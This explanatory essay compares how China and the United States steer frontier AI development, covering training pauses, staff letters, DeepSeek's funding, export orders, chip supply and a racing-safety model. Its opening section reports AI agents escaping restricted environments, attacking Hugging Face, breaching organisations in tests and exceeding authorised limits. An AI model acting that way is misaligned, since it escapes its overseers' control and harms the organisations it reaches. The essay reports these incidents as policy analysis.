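| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful actions | Two weeks, announced 18 August; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests |
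| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October; reported shelved on 28 September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | Six weeks, disclosed 30 November | Axios names no particular incident |

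OpenAI's training pauses have ended. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company tightened security and blocked internet access before resuming on 1 October. By 19 November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1.

The September pause was short but useful. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them get out, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it fixed the problems. But it could have run such tests before the September escape, and a company that waits for an incident leaves the same weaknesses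 open until then.

Three of the five measures in the table followed a security breach. The shelved release is better evidence of foresight, because OpenAI acted on warning signs in its own tests before the public could use the model. The delay in training Anthropic's next model may be another example. But both decisions came after a summer of incidents, so it is hard to know whether either company would have made the same decision in a year with fewer of them.

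All five measures concerned training, testing or an unreleased model, so the companies did not have to withdraw a product from paying customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work during the summer, so neither slowed down entirely alone. The pauses show that market firms can restrain themselves for days or weeks, mostly after something has gone wrong. No company has yet stopped for many months while a close rival continued, which would be a much harder test of restraint.

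Competition can also reward caution. A company may pause after a public failure because it wants to keep its customers' trust, though this incentive usually comes too late to prevent the first failure.

### What employees asked for

Some of the strongest evidence of competitive pressure comes from people inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, Stan reported on an open letter from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other firms (*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). The published letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,171 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

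The signatories feared that automated AI research could speed up progress until people no longer understood or controlled the resulting systems. They wrote that each company and country faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of deliberately slowing frontier AI development as a whole, but they did not ask for an immediate pause.

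By late November, according to Axios, many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones entirely. Axios did not say how many held each view, so its reporting is weaker evidence of staff opinion than the signed letter.

Company leaders have also asked for limits that would bind their rivals. On 30 November Amodei called for independent audits, evaluators stationed inside AI companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He suggested giving the government power to block training or releases, arguing that only a legal requirement could ensure that every company complied. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence and said developers should prove their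 safeguards before going further.

### Whose interests the warnings serve

In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies are asking for a slowdown just as Chinese open-weight models undercut their prices. The article also cites Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Rules that kept Chinese models out of the American market would protect American companies' revenue.

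David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would get rules that start-ups could not afford to follow.

But the companies' warning may be true even if it serves their commercial interests. Loke believes they genuinely worry about safety as well as sales. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute agrees that many of the concerns are sincere, but he doesn't want governments to let the companies form "a safety cartel". The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved their own closed models, so the companies can't have invented the danger to target China. Open-weight models carry the additional risk that users can remove their safeguards.

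A mandatory wait before a new model can help build its successor would slow the leading American companies, while limits on China's access to chips mainly burden their Chinese competitors. OpenAI reportedly supports the chip limits too. A policymaker might reasonably trust the companies more on proposals like the wait than on proposals like the chip limits, and could have independent experts write the rules in either case.

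The conflict of interest also supports part of the case against market competition. If commercial motives can shape which dangers a company talks about, they can also shape which ones it tests for and when it decides a model is safe enough to sell.

### The claim that a strong state could stop a company

Some people argue that this gives China an advantage. A government that can stop a company overnight could order every domestic developer to pause at once, so none would fall behind a less careful domestic competitor. This would address the problem that Anthropic gave as a reason for dropping its pledge, at least within one country. Chinese developers and their government might still fear losing ground to American developers.

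Chan says the party-state sets the rules for Chinese AI companies and has many ways to enforce them, as its crackdown on internet companies showed. It also overruled AI developers who wanted the H200 chips. But that decision was about self-reliance, and it shows only that Beijing can impose choices that hurt its companies. The Fable 5 order shows that Washington can also act quickly, although the order applied to one product and did not halt the whole industry.

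China's power to halt companies makes its AI safer only if the leadership learns of a danger in time and is willing to stop a model that is valuable to the state.

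## The view that the two systems differ less than their labels suggest

Some people doubt that China and the United States develop AI on different principles, an assumption shared by those who fear Chinese state direction and those who fear American competition. Private companies in fierce competition build China's leading models, and the US government intervenes more in its own AI industry each year. On this view, the labels "state-directed" and "market-led" explain little about either country's risks.

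O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, supports part of this view. It describes both governments as treating AI supremacy as a national security goal and using regulation to get ahead. But in The Ideas Letter, Bequelin calls the Chinese state's relationship to AI markedly different from the American one and argues that talk of a race hides the difference. Jernite and colleagues also see a contrast, since Chinese AI policy extends decades of industrial policy in which the state directs investment in infrastructure and research.

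### Competition among Chinese developers

China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. A company can make one by adjusting a model that somebody else trained, so the number of serious competitors is much smaller. Jernite and colleagues found 15 Chinese organisations publishing very large original models, which is a better guide to that number.

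Chinese AI companies do compete with one another. When DeepSeek released a cheap new model in September 2026, the share prices of its rivals MiniMax and Z.ai fell, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. The article also mentions a "DeepSeek death zone", in which competitors will struggle to survive unless they offer better performance or lower prices.

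If commercial rivalry makes American companies hurry, it should make Chinese companies hurry too. The risk also depends on the number of developers. Suppose again that each developer has an independent 2.4% chance of causing a serious harm. The chance that at least one does so is 11% with five developers and 31% with 15. The real increase would be smaller, because many of the 15 are unlikely to reach dangerous capabilities first.

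Government records provide the most systematic evidence on who builds Chinese AI. Since 2023, companies have had to file AI models with regulators before offering them to the Chinese public. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 of these records, up to November 2025, and called the result "a free-for-all, not a central plan". The records fall into two sets, one covering models and the services that run on them and the other covering particular functions, such as generating images or voices.

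Private companies dominated the filings throughout. Among state-owned companies, China Mobile filed three models, China Telecom five and the computing group Inspur seven. Public hospitals had introduced five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks seven customer-service assistants. Qian concludes that state bodies mostly build infrastructure and specialised applications, and leave the most capable models to private firms.

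Most of the leading private developers focused on products they could sell quickly, such as online shopping tools at Alibaba and entertainment at Tencent. DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose founders have both talked about AGI as a long-term goal, were in the minority.

However, a count of filings is a rough measure of state direction. It gives a bank's chatbot the same weight as DeepSeek's best model, and it includes all of DeepSeek's models as a single entry. It leaves out military projects and systems that companies use only internally. It also shows who built a model but not whether an official encouraged them to.

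Private firms decide what to build, but the registry gives the state some control over what reaches the public. A company can't launch a public model without filing, and registration typically takes two to five months.

### Plans, funds and subsidies

China's 2017 national AI plan directed existing government venture capital funds toward AI and created few new funding mechanisms. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese governments had run such funds since 2005 and set up an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018. The funds also reached inland regions that had no private venture capital.

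China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, ahead of the American share of 38%. The Chinese government's AI plan can't explain the whole increase, because it appeared partway through 2017 and private and foreign investors supplied much of the money.

The plan also did not account for the technology that now matters most. Chinese leaders in 2017 thought of AI mainly as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. They realised they had fallen behind when ChatGPT was released in 2022, and the Carnegie Endowment describes them as seemingly surprised again in early 2025, when DeepSeek caught up. The government is unlikely to have directed a success it did not expect, though its earlier spending may have helped train the engineers and build the data centres.

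China's newest plans put AI at the centre of economic policy. In *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, Kong and Li (2026) describe recommendations for the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan that combine "AI+" with state-backed infrastructure, including a national computing network and data centres in western China that serve the richer east. These plans come closer to state direction than anything in Qian's account of the developers, but they concern AI infrastructure and uses more than the design of models.

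Government-linked investors have also become more active in Chinese AI. They took part in fewer than 10 deals per year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook data cited in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026).

In those figures, a fund that supplies 2% of the money counts the same as one that supplies all of it. The figures may also reflect other investors pulling back. Chinese AI deals have been worth $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, down from $23.3 billion in 2021, and since January 2025 the US government has barred American investors from backing Chinese AI and chip companies.

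Much of the direct help comes from cities and districts rather than Beijing. Qian found that Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its rewards for filing a model from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, offers 50 million yuan for general-purpose models above a certain scale. Several local governments also give companies vouchers for computing time in data centres.

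These sums matter to a small company. MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 to rent the computing power to train its M1 model, which is less than Xuhui's largest reward. The sums matter much less to the leading companies, since Hangzhou's 50 million yuan is about 0.05% of what DeepSeek raised in its latest funding round.

Local rewards can also lead firms to produce the wrong things. Many local governments cite the number of models that companies file as a sign of innovation, so a firm may collect a reward for a model that adds nothing new. According to a Chinese report listed in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), something similar happened with silicon carbide, a material for power electronics. Local governments and companies gamed the permit system, the report says, and the industry ended up with too many basic products and too few advanced ones. This public money influences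 where firms locate and what they report, but Beijing may have little control over the result.

The Carnegie Endowment reports that state entities also took board seats at some technology companies during the crackdown that began in 2020. In the same campaign, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and stopped Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute. Companies still kept some influence. In 2023 Baidu and other firms quietly lobbied against a strict draft rule on generative AI, and the CAC softened it.

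### Who paid for DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a useful test because it is China's best-known private AI developer and now has state money too. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, refused outside investment for years and relied on his hedge fund. In May 2026, Lazarus reported that the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state fund that finances the country's largest chipmakers, would lead DeepSeek's first outside financing, of up to $7.35 billion. Lazarus wrote that the money had come from the Chinese government.

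The deal that closed in June looked quite different. *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026) puts the total at more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (TMTPost, 2026) gives the main contributions.

| Investor | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent | 10 |
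| CATL, a battery maker | 5 |
| JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital | 3 each |
| National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund | 1 |

The national AI fund supplied about 2% of the money, and the chip fund does not appear among the main investors at all.

The state did get better terms than anybody else. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, the other outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no withdrawals for five years. The state fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, which Tencent could not do despite investing ten times as much.

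Those votes can't have much influence by themselves. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* reports that an investment fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of about 351 billion yuan. At that price, the state's 1 billion yuan would buy around 0.3% of the company. The price became public only because a luggage maker had invested in the fund and had to tell the stock exchange. DeepSeek never announced the round, so most of what is known about it comes from unnamed sources.

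State investors contributed more in the second round, which DeepSeek was completing in October. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* puts the round at 105.5 billion yuan, with more than a fifth coming from the state. China Mobile and China Telecom were among the investors. *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*, a Reuters report in The Standard, describes many of the investors as backed by the state and big corporations.

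Liang again kept control. World Journal reports that most outside investors other than the national fund got no votes and had almost no room to negotiate, and that some state investors stayed out because of the deal's structure. At the round's valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, the new investors bought about 17% of DeepSeek, and a fifth of that is between 3% and 4% of the company.

Lazarus was therefore right that state money was becoming more important, but wrong about how much of the first round it would supply. Liang's position could weaken if DeepSeek's costs keep rising. The company took outside money partly to pay for computing capacity, and a founder who needs more money every few months may have to accept worse terms. DeepSeek is also preparing to go public, which would give it another source of money.

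### Orders that don't require shares

Beijing's most striking order to AI companies in 2026 concerned Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its developers started out in Beijing and Wuhan, launched it in March 2025, and moved the business to Singapore that summer. Meta bought the business that December for $2 billion.

On 27 April 2026, the NDRC ordered the companies to undo the sale. Its one-line statement, quoted in Crellin (2026), *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, prohibited foreign investment in Manus and gave no detailed reasons. According to O'Melveny, this was the first time Beijing had reversed a completed deal under its 2021 rules for reviewing foreign investment. The order referred to the Manus "project" rather than to a particular company, perhaps to make clear that moving to Singapore had not put the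 business beyond Beijing's reach.

The order worked. In August, Manus told some users to save their data before it deleted everything they had produced since the purchase, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that the original founders were running the company independently again by early September.

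Other restrictions followed the sale. Lazarus reports that in late April the NDRC quietly told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without its permission. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* says that government agencies began to require some founders, researchers and executives at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. China had long imposed such rules on nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies, but rarely on people at private firms.

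By September, some of these people's spouses and children needed permission too, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and nobody has published the number of people affected.

The Ministry of Commerce's October export proposal covers 23 AI technologies. It could restrict the transfer of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The proposal would exempt technology that developers have already published openly, and new open-source projects could get automatic licences.

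The ministry justifies its proposed export controls on safety grounds. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson warns that criminals or hostile groups could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, and says that AI must remain under human control. But the proposal would also restrict technology for making solar panels, which poses no comparable danger. An analyst in Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* sees the proposal as a response to Western restrictions on technology, though both motives may be real.

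These orders limit where companies, people and technology can go, but they don't set DeepSeek's research topics or deadlines. They could still affect safety. Limits on exporting the largest models might prevent some misuse abroad, while researchers who need permission to travel may be more careful about what they tell foreign colleagues.

### How Washington steers American companies

American developers depend mainly on private investors. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Straits Times, while DeepSeek's two funding rounds total about $22 billion. Lazarus contrasts this private funding with China's state-backed deals, but notes that the Trump administration has invested in some semiconductor and rare-earth companies. Those investments make the government a part-owner of the AI industry's suppliers rather than of AI developers.

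Both governments also influence companies through rules on foreign investment, ownership and exports. The American ban on investing in Chinese AI companies had nearly the same effect as Beijing's later requirement that American investment get its permission. Before Beijing reversed the sale of Manus, the first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. Beijing responded in 2020 by adding algorithms to its list of controlled exports.

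Washington's most forceful intervention was its order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, three days after the company released Fable 5. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in a dispute that March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered giving access to any foreign citizen anywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

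Anthropic said the government had not explained its security concern in detail. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), the company understood that officials knew of a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards that could let people use the model to find software flaws. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order. Outsiders therefore learned about as little from the US order as from the Chinese government's single sentence on Manus.

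The American order went further than the Chinese export proposal in one respect. Export law had traditionally dealt with the transfer of technology, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department extended it to people who only use a model. The Chinese proposal would let foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps, according to an account linked to state television and cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

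But the American order was much narrower and shorter. It named one company, and the Commerce Department ended it after 18 days, on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Lawyers openly questioned whether the order was legal. The Manus order was permanent and undid a purchase that had closed four months earlier.

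Much of the disagreement about the labels comes from whether people count the orders a government gives or the orders it could give. The two countries look fairly similar in the number of orders their governments gave to AI companies in 2026. But China is much more state-directed when measured by the orders its government could give, because American companies can challenge their government in court, while Chinese companies have little prospect of refusing the Party. Private firms may also comply with an order they expect before anyone gives it, and outsiders would see only a business decision.

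DeepSeek's financing is some evidence that Chinese firms do not always yield to the state. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept most state investors from having votes, and the state accepted this. But officials had less need of votes because they already controlled whether his engineers could travel.

### Where each country falls on the scale

The evidence supports different positions for different decisions.

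| Decision | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Research goals | Mostly market-led | Market-led |
| Money | Mixed | Mostly market-led |
| Chips | Mostly state-directed | Market-led at home, state-controlled for sales abroad |
| Release | Regulators involved before launch | Companies decide, but the government can intervene |

The two systems have similar research goals. Liang told investors that he would put basic research and AGI ahead of short-term profit, according to The Decoder, although the government's plans emphasise practical uses of AI throughout the economy. Most other Chinese developers build practical applications, but they would probably do so without a government plan because they need customers. The strongest sign of state direction would be a developer abandoning profitable research because officials wanted something else, and neither Qian's records nor the DeepSeek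 deal contains an example.

Funding is harder to classify as state or private because its source depends on what is being funded. Private investors and Liang supplied most of DeepSeek's capital, but the Chinese government reportedly plans to spend 2 trillion yuan (about $300 billion) on national computing infrastructure, roughly 13 times what DeepSeek raised across both rounds. If the plan goes ahead, even privately owned developers could come to depend on state data centres.

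Beijing's control is tightest over chips, as its refusal of Nvidia's H200 showed. The reported infrastructure plan would require 80% of its equipment to come from domestic suppliers, and DeepSeek's V4 model runs on Huawei chips. Even here, control is incomplete. According to one Chinese report in ETO's collection, big technology companies are increasingly buying Nvidia's B300 chips directly, despite American export controls. Washington decides which American chips may go to China, but it doesn't tell OpenAI or Google which chips to use.

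The two countries also differ clearly in how they control releases. Chinese developers must file a model before the public can use it, and since 16 October 2026 they must also register before transferring certain AI technologies abroad. ChinaTalk found no precedent for imposing such a requirement while the export list was still a draft, and thinks Beijing wants the information to help decide what to license. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations by 22 October, so the new step has not been much of an obstacle so far. American companies have no equivalent general duty to get federal clearance. Much of this difference would disappear if Washington routinely required licences like the one it demanded from Anthropic.

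## Whether state direction speeds up AI development

A country can move quickly in AI by building models more capable than any before them, or by getting its companies and public services to adopt existing models quickly. Building more capable models brings new dangerous capabilities sooner, while wider adoption increases the number of places where a known weakness can do damage. The Chinese state puts much more effort into speeding up adoption than into building more capable models.

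### Plans to spread AI

China's cabinet, the State Council, set out the AI+ initiative in August 2025, covering science, industry, consumer products, public services, government and international cooperation. Its main targets are for the rate of use of intelligent devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The State Council gave no formula for these rates, so a phone with a built-in assistant might count as much as a factory that runs on AI. Local officials already advertise the number of models that companies file, and they have good reason to count use broadly.

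Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution thinks this kind of work suits China, which he calls an "engineering state". In an essay for The Freedom Frequency, he points out that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States, so no Chinese data centre needs to go short of power. He also thinks China is better at coordinating the spread of AI through its economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, adds that the Chinese government can more easily override worries about lost jobs or intellectual property.

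There is less evidence that Chinese people and firms already use AI more than American ones. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But ChatGPT's users come from most of the world, so this comparison doesn't show in which country AI is spreading faster.

### Whether China is aiming at superhuman AI

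Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as "fast follow". On this account, Beijing expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, it will accept models one or two years behind the American ones and try to gain more from them by building them into robots, drones and weapons. The blog argues that leaders who expected superhuman AI soon would be less willing to let a rival get there first. This is an outsider's interpretation of Chinese thinking, but it fits the refusal of the H200 chips. Transformer reports evidence that Americans misread China's priorities when they think of AI development as a race.

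Alibaba, like DeepSeek and Moonshot, has larger ambitions for AI than the Chinese government does. In September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud computing conference that AGI was only a starting point on the way to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. Wang says some Chinese researchers expect to reach AGI by combining models with robots, which would make some of the work on practical uses part of the pursuit of AGI.

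Beijing could also change its mind, since its security officials now treat advanced foreign AI as a threat. One of them, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that AI in hostile hands could endanger China's political system and critical infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

### How far behind Chinese models are

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of capability. On that index, Chinese models have taken about seven months on average to match the best American model's score, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months, based on dozens of tests, and Wang puts it at six to nine.

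Epoch dates each model by its public release, which probably understates the American lead. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models inside the company for months, while there is some evidence that Chinese developers rush to release theirs. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this, bringing the gap to about nine months.

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, compared DeepSeek's models with several American ones by the share of tasks they completed on 19 tests. The largest gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. All of those models are now out of date. A gap in tasks completed also measures something different from a gap in months, because a seven-month gap means a small difference in ability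 when progress is slow and a large one when it is fast.

The lag in months is more useful for estimating when risks will arise. If Chinese developers match Anthropic's Mythos about half a year after it appeared, defenders have that long to fix the software flaws such a model can find.

### How much of the gap comes from chips

Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train models and run them for customers. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, puts the figure at about nine times. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad.

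IFP calculates from past trends that a 16-fold advantage should put American models about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. At that rate, Wang's sevenfold figure implies a lead of about nine months. Chip supply can therefore explain the whole measured gap, and it is unclear why Chinese models aren't further behind.

IFP's explanation is *distillation*, in which a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. IFP estimates that this recovers about six and a half months, equivalent to having four times as many chips. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Chinese developers also gain by waiting, because they can read about techniques that already work and buy training data after its price has fallen. ChinaTalk compares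 them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader.

American developers are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But a customer who uses a model to write software can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and a Chinese developer can learn from that.

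Much of China's chip shortage comes from foreign export controls. Since 2019, the American and Dutch governments have kept China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. Since December 2024, American rules have also banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in about 16% of its AI chips this year. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

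Even so, about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027. This year, Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the export limits, and smugglers supply other chips. The largest source is renting. ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and in 2025 four Chinese engineers carried training data to rented servers in Malaysia on 60 hard drives in suitcases.

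The gap between Chinese and American models is a poor measure of whether state direction or markets develop AI faster, because part of the gap comes from these controls, which one government placed on another country's industry.

### What the Chinese state adds

The best evidence that the Chinese state can speed up innovation comes from facial recognition. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studies Chinese companies that sold this technology to public security agencies. A company that works for the police may get access to their surveillance video and can reuse the resulting data and algorithms in products for shops or banks.

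The economists estimated how much video each agency could collect and compared the companies' output before and after they won contracts. Companies whose contracts gave them access to a lot of data later developed substantially more commercial software than companies whose contracts gave them little. Both groups had government customers, so the money or prestige of a police contract is unlikely to be the only cause of the difference. The result suggests that government data helped the industry grow, although nobody had ordered the companies to develop the commercial products.

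The finding may not apply to chatbots and other language models, because they learn mostly from text, which police cameras don't record. Qian points out in a December 2026 article for ChinaTalk that Chinese and American developers do their initial training on much the same internet data, most of it Western. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and platforms such as WeChat prevent outside developers from collecting their content. Progress also increasingly depends on later training with specialised data and exercises. One estimate puts this stage at about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and 55% by late 2026. The Chinese industry that supplies such data is still young, and Chinese AI developers buy some of their data from abroad.

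Cheap electricity makes less efficient chips less expensive to run, but it can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. The state has not closed the talent gap either. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American ones in 2025. Salaries at Chinese developers are about an eighth of those at American ones. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so private revenue currently does much more to advance frontier AI in the United States than public money does in China.

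### Orders to use Chinese chips

Beijing's wish for self-reliance has probably slowed China's own developers. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. After persistent technical problems, DeepSeek switched back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model. The model missed its planned May launch. Preparing the data also took longer than expected, so the chips may not explain the entire delay.

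The refusal of the H200 also hurt developers who wanted those chips, because they had to look for weaker or more expensive substitutes. Wang counts Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips among the burdens on Chinese developers and expects domestic chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. The policy slows developers at the frontier for now, though it may still succeed in the long run if guaranteed customers help Huawei improve.

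### A model of racing and safety

A race may make AI more dangerous, whichever country is faster. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams competing to develop the first very powerful AI. In the model, each team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions.

In the model, a team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its progress is *c* − *s*, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

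Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. The other team can win only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's *s* by more than Δ, so the most it can gain from winning is just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It will accept second place as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ. Rearranging this gives the highest level of safety that the leader can afford:

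*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and hostility is 0.5. The leader can set its safety level as high as 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and still win, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The other team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but that win would be worth just under 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the other team has no reason to try. The table shows the chance of disaster for other leads and levels of hostility.

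| Leader's advantage | Hostility 0.25 | Hostility 0.5 | Hostility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the hostility. The model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so these percentages are not forecasts. The formula uses the hostility of the trailing team, since that team decides whether to gamble.

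Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Information about other teams can increase it too. Suppose two completely hostile teams each have a capability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If neither knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know both capabilities, the average chance is 67%, because teams with almost equal capabilities give up nearly all their precautions. Published measurements of the gap between China and the United States could have a similar effect when the gap is small.

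*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a developer that thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. This belief adds D(π_self − π_rival) to the benefit of winning, where D is the damage from a disaster and π_self and π_rival are the developer's estimates of the chance that its own AI and its rival's turn out safe. If a disaster would do 1,000 units of damage, and the developer gives its own AI a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's 70%, the benefit of winning rises by 200 units. If both developers think this way, both hurry, and at least one of them is wrong. Believing that China's safety culture is worse therefore gives careful American developers a reason to race, even if they are right.

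All of these models depend on a prize large enough to race for. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) mentions challenges to the idea that winning would bring a decisive advantage. It also describes earlier work that treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which both countries would be better off if they both held back, but neither can be sure the other will. If that work is right, each country needs reassurance that the other will hold back more than it needs a larger lead.

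### Slowing down by no more than the lead

The size of the lead became a political question in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what badly controlled agents might do. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

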